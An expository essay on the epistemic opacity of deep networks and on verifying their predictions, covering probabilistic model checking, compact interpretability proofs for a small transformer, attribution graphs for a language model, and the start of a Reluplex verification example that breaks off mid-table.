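# Epistemic opacity of deep learning models and what it means for verifying their predictions

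## Deep networks, epistemic opacity and probabilistic model checking: the concepts

A deep learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which a training algorithm sets from examples. Scientists and engineers use such models to predict how proteins fold, classify images and produce text. Someone who can inspect every parameter and intermediate value may still be unable to explain, in terms of the protein or the image, why a given input led to a particular output. Philosophers of science call such a process epistemically opaque.

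Opacity is a practical problem for anyone who has to vouch for a deep network's next prediction. Formal verification is an established way to vouch for a system by proving mathematically that a model of it meets a stated requirement. Deep networks are often too large to verify whole, so verifiers tend to use a smaller model, such as a handful of states with probabilities for the steps between them, and prove that this model meets the requirement. How far the proof applies to the network depends on where the smaller model came from.

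### What a deep network computes

The simplest deep networks are feedforward networks, in which numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The later layers consist of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The result, which the neuron passes on, is its activation. The most popular activation function, according to the review *Model checking deep neural networks* (2025), is the rectified linear function or ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x). For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 0.5 and −1 and bias 0.2, inputs of 3 and 1 give a sum of 0.7, and the neuron passes on 0.7. Inputs of 1 and 2 give a sum of −1.3, and it passes on 0. A network counts as deep when it has more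 than one layer between input and output.

A network that sorts inputs into classes usually ends in a softmax, a formula that turns the last layer's scores z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to one:

softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The softmax formula converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It does not guarantee that the top class will be correct in 67 out of 100 such cases, although the outputs look like probabilities and people often read them that way. How often the top class is correct has to be measured.

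Engineers choose the architecture (the number of neurons, their arrangement, the activation function) but not the weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how training sets these. Researchers supply examples labelled with the right answers and choose a loss function, such as the squared difference between prediction and answer. The usual algorithm is a form of gradient descent. It computes how the average loss would change with a small change in each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The researchers then test the network on examples they had held back. If it does well, they usually put it to use. Otherwise, they change the settings and train again.

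Nobody writes down the rule a trained network uses to tell one class from another. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers design the rules of training, and the specific behaviours emerge from those. In *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, Buijsman and Durán (2024) contrast networks with older scientific models. An equation in a conventional climate model has a term for temperature, whereas a network typically has millions of weights, or trillions in the largest cases, none of which explicitly stands for a physical quantity.

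### Epistemic opacity

Writers on machine learning have adopted the definition of epistemic opacity that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if, at t, X does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, where a scientist may know the starting equations but cannot follow the computation from them to the output.

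In this sense, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give the example of a short program in machine code that prints "hello world". Its execution is opaque to most people, but not to a programmer who knows the machine's circuitry and can therefore justify every step. Opacity can also change over time. Humphreys remarks that the opacity between model and application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate.

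Humphreys also has a stronger notion, on which a process is essentially opaque to X if X, given X's nature, could not come to know all the relevant elements. Durán and Formanek read "could not" as a matter of what human beings can do with finite time, finite space and finite mental capacity. If it meant logical impossibility, hardly anything would be essentially opaque, because there is no contradiction in a person surveying a trillion steps. Theirs seems the only reading that makes the notion useful, though it leaves the boundary vague because it doesn't specify how much time is too much.

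Stein and Raidl distinguish two kinds of opacity in a trained network. Learning opacity means that researchers do not understand how the weights evolved during training, while prediction opacity means that they do not know which real-world patterns the finished function encodes. Prediction opacity matters more for verification, since the weights are fixed once training ends. Durán and Formanek also distinguish having access to the steps of a process from being able to survey them. A person can have complete access to a network and still be unable to survey it, since checking a billion multiplications at one per second would take about 32 years.

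Even someone who checked every step of a network's calculation would learn only that the arithmetic was right. Alvarado and Humphreys, quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), add that the features inside such a model may not correspond to any familiar concept. The "relevant elements" could therefore be either the arithmetic steps or the features that explain why the answer is a good one, and a network might be transparent in one respect but opaque in the other. Humphreys does not settle which is meant, conceding in a footnote that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. Expertise does not necessarily help either, as *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) stresses that deep learning is opaque to its own programmers as well as to users. How far researchers can reduce the opacity by studying the parts of a network is an empirical question.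 Whether essential opacity rules out justified belief in the outputs is a philosophical one, and Durán and Formanek hold that it does not.

### Testing and formal verification

Opacity prevents people from checking a prediction by following the computation step by step, but they can still run the system and observe what happens, or prove something about its outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* distinguishes these two approaches to checking software. Testers run the program and compare what it does with what it should do, while formal verifiers prove mathematically that it is correct, without running it.

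The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. The objection is especially strong for networks, because their possible inputs are so numerous. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness can take about 10 to the power 1,888 forms, and any test set covers a negligible fraction of them. Testing does support statistical conclusions. If testers draw 1,000 inputs at random and see no failure, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, *for inputs drawn in the same way*. Networks tend to fail when later inputs differ from the tested ones, a difference engineers call a distribution shift. Buijsman and Durán report that a network that stood in for part of a climate model had scored well on its test set but could not handle sea-surface temperatures more than 4 kelvin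 warmer than those in its training data.

Termine's *Probabilistic Model Checking with Markov Models Semantics* sets out three steps for formally verifying ordinary programs. The verifier builds a mathematical model of the program, writes a specification of the intended behaviour in a formal language, and shows that the model satisfies the specification. The model and the specification can both be sets of formulas about what the system does, but a mismatch with the real system requires a different correction in each case. If the model states that the system errs one time in five from a given state, and the real system errs one time in three, the modeller must correct the model. If the specification requires the system to err less than one time in twenty, and the real system errs more often, the engineers must repair the system.

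A proof about a model of a program does not establish that the model is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the transition systems that verifiers use as hypotheses about the program, which they have to test against its actual runs. The philosopher James Fetzer raised a related objection, that deductive proof can apply only to abstract programs, while claims about physical machines have to be checked by observation. Termine accepts this but argues that verification is still useful, because design faults arise at the abstract level and a proof can rule them out there, even though it cannot rule out a faulty chip.

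A modeller of ordinary software can start from readable code. The equivalent for a neural network is its weights, which are exact but give almost no indication of which states and steps to put in a model. The modeller must therefore either encode all of the network's arithmetic or find another source for the states.

### Markov models, PCTL and PRISM

A state-transition model consists of a set of states and the possible steps between them. A discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) adds a probability to every step. Formally, it has a finite set of states S, a starting distribution, and a matrix T whose entry T(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, so each row adds up to one. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. This relies on the assumptions that the next step depends only on the present state and that the probabilities stay the same over time.

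A Markov decision process (MDP) has choices as well as probabilities. In Termine's illustration, an agent may either roll a die or toss a coin. Each face of the die has probability one sixth, but the model assigns no probability to the agent's choice between die and coin. A policy is a rule that settles every choice, and it turns the MDP into an ordinary Markov chain. Verifiers use unresolved choices to represent whatever they do not know or control. The manual for the model checker PRISM recommends an MDP when there are decisions to optimise or the environment is unknown.

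For stating requirements, Hansson and Jonsson introduced probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (2017) gives its grammar. Some formulas are true or false of a state, others of a path. A path formula can claim that something holds at the next step (X), that one thing holds until another does (U), or that it does so within k steps (U≤k). The operator P then turns a claim about paths back into a claim about a state, by putting a bound on their probability. In PRISM's notation

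P<0.05 [ F "error" ]

holds of a state if the probability of eventually (F) reaching an error from there is below 0.05. With "=?" in place of the bound, PRISM returns the probability itself. A bound on the number of steps gives requirements such as a probability of at most 10⁻⁸ that the system fails within the next 100 steps, an example from the handbook chapter *Model Checking Probabilistic Systems*. In an MDP the bound has to hold under every policy.

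Probabilistic model checking automatically computes whether a Markov model satisfies such a formula. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace it to 1980s work on randomised algorithms, where chance and concurrency together made correctness hard to establish by hand. PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset are now mature general-purpose tools. The models can be very large, as in an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that used chains with more than ten billion states.

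In an application like that one, many of the probabilities are known because an engineer wrote the random choice into the protocol. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that biological mechanisms are often poorly understood, so researchers use model checking to try out a hypothesised model and compare the results with laboratory experiments. A chain that stands in for a deep network is, in this respect, more like the biologist's model than the protocol designer's.

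### A chain with four states

Suppose a system begins in a state "start". It moves to a state "doubt" with probability 0.2 and otherwise finishes correctly. From "doubt" it may return to "start", finish, or err.

| From | to start | to doubt | to finished | to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| doubt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| finished | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

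What is the probability that it ever errs? Write p(s) for that probability from state s. From "error" it is 1, and from "finished" it is 0, because the system never leaves that state. For the other two states, each value is the average of the values one step on:

p(start) = 0.2 × p(doubt)

p(doubt) = 0.5 × p(start) + 0.2

Putting the second equation into the first gives p(start) = 0.1 × p(start) + 0.04, hence p(start) = 0.04/0.9, or about 0.044. One can check this by adding up paths. The system errs on its first doubt with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04; it goes round the loop and errs on its second with a tenth of that, on its third with a hundredth, and 0.04 + 0.004 + 0.0004 + … comes to the same sum. Model checkers do this on a larger scale, since reaching a given set of states always comes down to a system of linear equations, which has, as Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of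 Probabilistic Systems*, puts it, a unique solution. (The solution is unique only after one has set the hopeless states to 0, as with "finished" above. Its own equation would read p = p and allow any value.)

The chain satisfies P<0.05 [ F "error" ]. If we change the last two figures in the row for "doubt" so that the system finishes with probability 0.2 and errs with probability 0.3, the same algebra gives 0.06/0.9, about 0.067, and the requirement fails. It already fails when the probability of erring from "doubt" reaches 0.225. The calculation is correct in both cases, but the result depends on that probability, and the model checker cannot determine whether 0.2 or 0.225 is the right value.

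### How an abstraction relates to its original

An abstraction is a simpler model used in place of a system, with some of the system's detail left out. How that detail is left out determines what a verifier may conclude about the original system.

A *covering* abstraction includes everything the original can do, and usually more. If no path in it leads to an error, then no path in the original does. Probabilities work in a similar way. Suppose a verifier knows only that the probability of erring from "doubt" is between 0.2 and 0.3, with the return to the start fixed at 0.5. An MDP can allow any row for "doubt" between the two versions above, and the highest probability of error under any policy is then 0.067. The system therefore errs with probability at most 0.067, even if the true figure for "doubt" varies within that range from one visit to the next. This bound is sound, meaning that the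 verifier computes it on the abstraction and it is guaranteed for the original. However, a covering abstraction may raise false alarms. The true probability of error could well be 0.044, and the verifier would still be unable to confirm that it is below 0.05. The usual remedy is to refine the abstraction wherever it produces an error that the original cannot, and *Model checking deep neural networks* describes counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique that automates this process.

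Alternatively, the verifier can *cut the original short*, keeping part of its behaviour exactly and recording how much probability is missing. Termine uses a construction of this sort in a proof about chains with rewards, where all probability remaining beyond a certain limit flows into an extra "sink" state. Cutting the four-state chain, with its original figures, after two steps gives a probability of 0.04 for error and 0.1 for paths that are back at the start with their outcome undecided. The true probability of error therefore lies between 0.04 and 0.14. After four steps the range is 0.044 to 0.054, which is still too wide to show whether the requirement is met. After six steps it is 0.0444 to 0.0454, which is narrow enough. Without the record of the missing probability, the verifier would have only the lower figure, which cannot show that the probability of error is low enough.

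Most of the difficulties arise when the verifier *estimates* the abstraction from samples. Someone watches the system, counts how often it moves from each state to each other state, and writes the frequencies into the matrix. If the system erred on 20 of 100 observed visits to "doubt", the estimate is 0.2, with a 95% margin of roughly 0.08 either way. Holding the return to the start at 0.5, that puts the overall probability of error anywhere between 0.027 and 0.062, on both sides of the requirement. Narrowing the margin to 0.025 would take nearly a thousand visits. (Statistical model checking also relies on samples, but there the analyst simulates a model already in hand, and the uncertainty concerns only the answer.)

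More data shrinks this margin but doesn't fix two other problems. First, the samples reflect the conditions in which they were collected, so a distribution shift can leave every estimate in the matrix out of date. Second, the states may be too coarse. If the system errs rarely on a first doubt and often on a third, a chain with a single "doubt" state combines the two into one probability, which may be accurate as an average over whole runs but badly wrong for a particular run. Existing formalisms address part of this. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention uncertain Markov models, which include the uncertainty from data-driven modelling in the analysis, and PRISM accepts models with intervals in place of single probabilities. Intervals turn an estimated abstraction into a covering one if they contain the true probabilities, but when the intervals come from samples, we can claim this only with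 some degree of confidence.

When a team announces a proof that a system containing a deep network errs with probability below 0.05, the first question is what the team checked. It could be the network with its actual weights, a Markov chain built to cover the network, or a Markov chain estimated by observing it. The second question is what the team showed about that object, which may be a bound for every input, an average over runs, or a statement that holds with 95% confidence. The third question, usually the hardest, is what else must be true for the result to hold for the next prediction.

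## Explaining a network's workings: from a small transformer to large language models

One way to justify trusting a network's next prediction would be to understand how the network computes it. Access to every weight is usually not enough to gain that understanding, and some of the reasons also limit what anyone can prove about the network.

### Where the opacity comes from

The most obvious obstacle is the number of parameters. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) proposes testing whether a property makes models opaque by adding it to a model that everyone considers transparent and seeing whether people can still follow the model. A small decision tree is transparent because it has only a handful of nested if-else rules, but people can't follow a tree with a million, even though each rule is just as simple. Models that add up evidence also become opaque as they grow.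 If a program rates a short film review as positive, we can point to four favourable words that outweigh two unfavourable ones, but this kind of explanation no longer helps when thousands of words count on each side. Size also makes networks hard to compare. Ten neurons in a layer can be arranged in more than 3.5 million orders without changing the function the network computes.

Other philosophers attribute the opacity to the lack of assigned meaning in the hidden layers, which lie between input and output. Søgaard replies that scientists routinely use intermediate quantities. Mass, for example, is the product of volume and density, and a decision tree doesn't become opaque when one of its rules refers to mass. If a hidden neuron combines too many inputs for anyone to grasp, the problem is again size. This reply seems too quick, because mass has a name and a place in a theory, whereas a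 neuron's mixture of pixels may match nothing anyone has a word for.

Søgaard also gives the example of clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups with no direct real-world counterpart. Most people call these algorithms transparent, but people who can follow the sorting rule may still not know what the groups are.

Researchers who hoped to give each neuron a meaning also found that a typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "mentions Texas") than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) describes the features as directions that are nearly at right angles to each other.

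Two neurons that can take negative activations are enough to show the principle. Suppose they represent three features as pairs of activations, with A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows 120 degrees apart. The first neuron then responds to all three features, and a value of −0.5 could mean either B or C. A later layer can still recover the features. It multiplies the pair by each feature's arrow, component by component, and adds the results, which gives 1 for the feature that is present and −0.5 for the other two. A ReLU then turns −0.5 into 0. The scheme suits features that rarely occur together, because A and B at once each come out at half strength, and all three cancel to zero. With two neurons, anyone can work this out on paper, which fits Søgaard's view that the obstacle to understanding is size. In a large model, nobody knows in advance what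 the directions are or how many there are.

Even an explanation that fits the behaviour may be only one of several. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* discusses LIME, a program that explains a classifier's decision, such as a medical diagnosis, by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for similar inputs. Doctors can read the resulting reasons, but LIME constructs them without looking inside the classifier, which weighs hundreds or thousands of tiny factors.

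Researchers who look inside language models can still reach different accounts of how they work. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For sums like 36 + 59, they found some components that track the approximate size of the answer and others that work like a lookup table, in which a final 6 and a final 9 lead to a final 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work they discuss, described addition in language models as a kind of clock arithmetic, in which a model works separately with the remainders after division by numbers such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, then combines the results. The two accounts overlap, since a last digit is a remainder after division by 10. But some of the important components Ameisen and colleagues found do not fit the clock account, and they concede that their way of splitting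 up the computation may not be the simplest.

### What kinds of opacity there are

Creel distinguishes three things people may want to know about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Each can be missing when the others are present. Cosmologists knew which calculation they wanted from two standard software packages, but coding errors emerged only when a team compared the packages' results. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics, which reading the code would not reveal.

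According to Creel, someone who can trace every neuron's response to an image knows, in a sense, how the code produces the classification, but still lacks functional transparency about the procedure the network has learned.

Søgaard instead distinguishes inference-opacity (experts cannot explain in general why the network gives a certain output for a certain input) from training-opacity (they cannot explain how its parameters resulted from the training data). The two are close to Stein and Raidl's prediction opacity and learning opacity. Søgaard compares this distinction with one the philosopher Boge drew in 2022 between how-opacity, which concerns how a network changes in response to data, and what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned. Boge holds that what-opacity cannot be reduced to how-opacity, and researchers can indeed investigate the two separately. For example, if physicists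 remove all information about a particle's mass from the data and the network's predictions get much worse, they learn something about what the network relied on without having to know how training changed it.

Boge also regards what-opacity as unique to deep networks. Søgaard disagrees, on the grounds that other large models are just as hard to see through, and applies the test described above to five properties that writers have blamed:

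| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? | Søgaard's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large size | Yes | No | Even in a huge decision tree, each parameter reflects a statistic that is easy to compute |
| Continuous values | No | No | A rule about a person's height and age is easy to follow |
| Nonlinearity | No | No | Simple tax systems have thresholds too |
| No assigned meaning | No | No | A rule may refer to a compound quantity such as mass |
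| Training in small batches | No | Yes | Even two parameters can depend on the order of millions of examples |

The last row has an exception for algorithms that are guaranteed to reach the same result in any order. Søgaard conjectures that size is the only source of inference-opacity, based on having found no small model that is inference-opaque.

If the conjecture is right, the remedy is to replace the network with something smaller, but this trades faithfulness to the network for a shorter explanation. Søgaard compares it to summarising a novel, where a half-page summary leaves out more than a full page does. Existing methods can remove 19 out of 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000, far too many to grasp. Much simpler approximations exist, but they tend to be unreliable.

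### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measured a trade-off of this kind on a network small enough to explain almost completely. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights which procedure it follows.

The network is trained to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The network is a transformer, the type behind modern language models, but with a single layer and about 8,300 parameters. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points. On average, a copy gets 99.92% of all inputs right and about 13,000 wrong.

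The layer contains one attention head, which compares the last number in the sequence with each of the four numbers and scores each comparison. A softmax converts the scores into four weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average information about the four numbers and passes the result to the output, which scores each of the 64 possible answers. The model gives the answer with the highest score. We can divide this computation exactly into three paths. The QK circuit sets the weights, the OV circuit determines what each number contributes to the output, and a direct path connects the last number to the output, bypassing the head.

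The researchers found that the attention score hardly depends on the last number and rises steadily with the number it is compared to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4 on average. For the input 10, 12, 11, 9, the weights would be about 6%, 71%, 21% and 2%. The OV circuit copies the numbers it receives by raising their output scores, so 12 gets the highest score. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and only about 0.01% of inputs contain nothing larger.

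Almost everything else in the network was unimportant. When the researchers deleted the part of the attention score that depends on a number's position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. They also examined the 64-by-64 table of attention scores for all pairs of numbers. If the explanation were exactly right, all rows of this table would be the same, making it a rank-one matrix (one whose rows are all multiples of a single list). The actual table is a sum of rank-one matrices, the largest about 620 times the size of the next.

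### From the explanation to a proved bound

Experiments support this explanation well but do not prove it. To get a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that take a model's weights and return a number b. For each program, they proved that b is never higher than the model's true accuracy, for any model of this architecture. Running the program on a particular model then proves that the model is right on at least a fraction b of inputs. The explanation only guides the design of the program. If it is wrong about some model, the program returns a low b, and the guarantee is weak but still true. The researchers measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

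The simplest program tries all 16.8 million inputs. It returns the exact accuracy, needs about 140 trillion operations, and uses no explanation at all.

A much shorter proof uses the division into paths. In the input 5, 12, 40, 20, for example, a mixture of 5 and 12 cannot push the model further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone, because the head forms a weighted average. So if the model is right on the simpler inputs that keep the 40 and the final 20, such as 5, 5, 40, 20 and 12, 12, 40, 20, it must also be right on the original. The program therefore checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, and it saves more time by assuming the least favourable order. This is called the "cubic proof" because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values. The proof takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than trying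 every input, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. The difference from 99.92% comes from inputs that the models get right but the proof cannot certify.

Shorter proofs have to rely on the rest of the explanation. Since small numbers receive little attention, the program can assume the worst contribution that any sufficiently small number could make and check that case once, instead of examining each number. It can also treat the direct path as if the last number always had its most harmful value. The table gives averages over the 151 models, with operation counts rounded to a power of two.

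| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a rank-one attention table | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, with approximations for attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the approximation errors | 2²² | 0.0003% |

The guarantee in the last row covers fewer than 60 of the 16.8 million inputs. The operation counts also stop falling after the third row. The later proofs are shorter in theory, since the number of operations they need grows more slowly with the size of the network, but this makes little difference with only 64 possible numbers.

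To measure how much of a model a proof leaves unexplained, Gross and colleagues counted the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully. Treating the model as a black box requires 64 output scores for every input, about a billion numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 and the shorter ones between 4,000 and 8,000. The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the model. Among proofs of the same type that treat the attention table as rank-one, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose table was closer to rank-one. For the type with the clearest trend, closeness to rank-one accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee between models.

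These proofs apply to the network itself, with its actual weights. They establish its average accuracy over all inputs, each counted as equally likely. That average does not apply to someone who enters mostly very small numbers, which the network copies least reliably. The method extends to other distributions, but the user has to know which one applies. The cubic proof gives a stronger guarantee for the inputs it certifies one by one, because the network's answer to each is correct however often that input occurs.

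### Why small errors add up

All the shorter proofs lose accuracy by assuming the worst about several things separately. Suppose the model's safety margin on an input is the sum of two quantities that depend on the same number. When that number is small, the quantities are 0 and 10, and when it is large, they are 10 and 0, so the margin is always 10. A program that computes the minimum of each quantity separately gets 0 and 0, which implies that the margin could be as low as 0. Gross and colleagues partly fixed this by moving the average effect of the shared number from one quantity to the other before computing the minimum. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

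The remedy works because the researchers know what the two quantities have in common. They don't know what the small errors have in common when they approximate each matrix by its main pattern. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Approximating the finished table leaves only a small error, but computing the table first takes time. A program can save that time by approximating each of the four matrices and then calculating the largest error the four approximations could produce together. This bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

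A rough calculation shows how this happens. Suppose each of the four errors is a 32 × 32 matrix filled with +1 and −1 at random. Every entry in their product is then a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms, each +1 or −1. Most of these cancel, leaving a total whose size is typically around √32,768, or 181. A proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for all the terms having the same sign, so its bound is 32,768, about 180 times too large. Each further matrix multiplication increases this ratio by a factor of the square root of the width, which is less than 6 here but 64 in a network 4,096 wide.

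A short argument for why the errors cancel would help, but Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is none that people could understand, and that the only option is to multiply everything out. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with arguments about what typically happens. Such arguments might give useful estimates for larger networks, but they would not give sound bounds.

### What researchers can explain in large language models

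A large language model has too many possible inputs to try them all, many layers in which errors can build up, and usually no specification as clear as "output the largest number". Researchers have therefore focused on explaining single outputs and testing those explanations by experiment.

A prominent example is Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. The method starts with a second network, trained to imitate the neurons in the model's layers using up to 30 million artificial features. Training penalises inaccurate imitation and the use of many features at once, with the aim of undoing superposition. On average, about 235 features are active for each token (a word or part of a word), and researchers label them by looking at the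 texts that activate them. For a given prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and remove the less important ones. In the resulting graph, nodes represent features and arrows represent their contributions. The graph also contains "error nodes", which represent whatever the second network failed to imitate and cannot be interpreted.

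The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the Texas step helps cause the original answer.

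Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in these cases it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they investigated. For the other poems, they could not tell whether the model had not planned its rhymes or the method had missed the planning.

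Ameisen and colleagues measured how much remained unexplained. When the imitation replaced the neurons of a small 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. They used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. Adding the error nodes makes the match perfect for a given prompt, but only because they contain whatever the imitation missed. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes.

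Making a graph small enough to read further reduces its completeness. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, which measures how much of the important influence comes from features rather than errors. The score fell to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27. Søgaard describes this trade-off, which resembles the one between proof length and tightness. But each score is measured on a single prompt and does not establish how complete a graph for another prompt would be.

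Errors also accumulate from layer to layer. When the researchers changed a feature in both the original model and the model behind the graph, the effects one layer later were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. In the compact proofs for the small transformer, only the bound on the error grew, while the actual error stayed small. Here the discrepancy itself grows, so a cleverer proof would not remove it.

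Attribution graphs also don't explain how attention weights are computed. They take the weights from the original model as given, so they show what information moved between words but not why it moved. The transformer that finds the largest number compares the numbers when it computes its attention weights. An attribution graph of that network would show the largest number being copied to the output, but not how the network picked it out. Gross and colleagues explain attention but not layers of ordinary neurons, because their network has none.

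### Is the opacity shrinking?

Ameisen and colleagues found that larger sets of features gave more accurate and more interpretable imitations of a model, although with diminishing returns. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made circuit tracing available for popular models with public weights, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way for language models to label features, which is slow work. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses a single graph to show which components influence each other, by what route, and which words of the prompt mattered. On the Pythia family of language models, the graph's scores predicted the effects of disabling components, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.96 within a layer. The graph also recovered two circuits that researchers had already established by other methods.

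These are real advances in knowing which parts matter, but a rank correlation only shows that the graph puts the effects in roughly the right order. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which builds attribution graphs from a different decomposition of a model, calls its own explanations incomplete because such a graph records how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that connects them. Nobody can therefore calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Verifying a model requires that function, because a bound has to cover inputs for which no one has drawn a graph.

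*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues that the obstacle to explaining large models is fundamental, not just a matter of unfinished work. To make a large model intelligible, researchers must divide it into smaller objects, and they do so using human categories that need not match the model's representations. On this view, large models owe some of their performance to representing things in ways that do not follow human concepts, and interpretability research tries to reverse this by translating those representations into human concepts. If so, better tools would improve the translation but never produce a full explanation.

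The argument is persuasive against the hope of a complete explanation, but less so against explanations in general, since every explanation leaves something out and what matters is whether we can tell how much. Gross and colleagues also used a human category, "larger numbers get more attention", and what it left out lowered the accuracy they could guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity. This grading is not yet practical for large language models because errors compound, so researchers have to rely on experiments such as the one with Texas and California. These experiments can show that an explanation is partly right, but they don't limit how much it could be missing.

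A guarantee does not always require an explanation of how the network works. Of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues compared, the one with the tightest bound treats the network as a black box and tries every input. Its only drawback is the computation it needs, which is already close to the feasible limit for inputs of four numbers.

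## Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network exactly

The network's inputs include distances and speeds, which can take any value within a range, so it is impossible to try every input as with the small transformer. But a network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, and a program can handle a whole linear piece at once. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used this to prove properties of a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Their proofs did not use probabilities or explain how the networks work.

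### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft, the "ownship", on how to respond to a nearby aircraft, the "intruder". Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns that it would be too large for the memory of certified aircraft hardware. They then trained neural networks to replace the table, using less than three megabytes.

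There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers as input, which are the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs scores for five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers, with 300 ReLU units in total, and about 13,000 parameters.

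Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because they could still give a faulty advisory in a case between the simulated ones.

### From ReLU units to linear constraints

A network with two hidden units, similar to one that Katz and colleagues use as an illustration, is enough to show the method. The first unit receives the input x, the second receives −x, and the output y is the sum of their activations. We give each unit one variable b for the sum it receives and another, f, for the activation it passes on:

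b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂

f₁ = max(0, b₁), f₂ = max(0, b₂)

The first line is linear. The second is not, but each ReLU has two linear cases. Either the unit is active, with b ≥ 0 and f = b, or it is inactive, with b ≤ 0 and f = 0.

Suppose that y must stay below 1.2 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The verifier searches for a counterexample by adding the constraints −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.2, and then goes through the cases:

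| First unit | Second unit | What follows | Can y reach 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0 and y = x, so y ≤ 1 | no |
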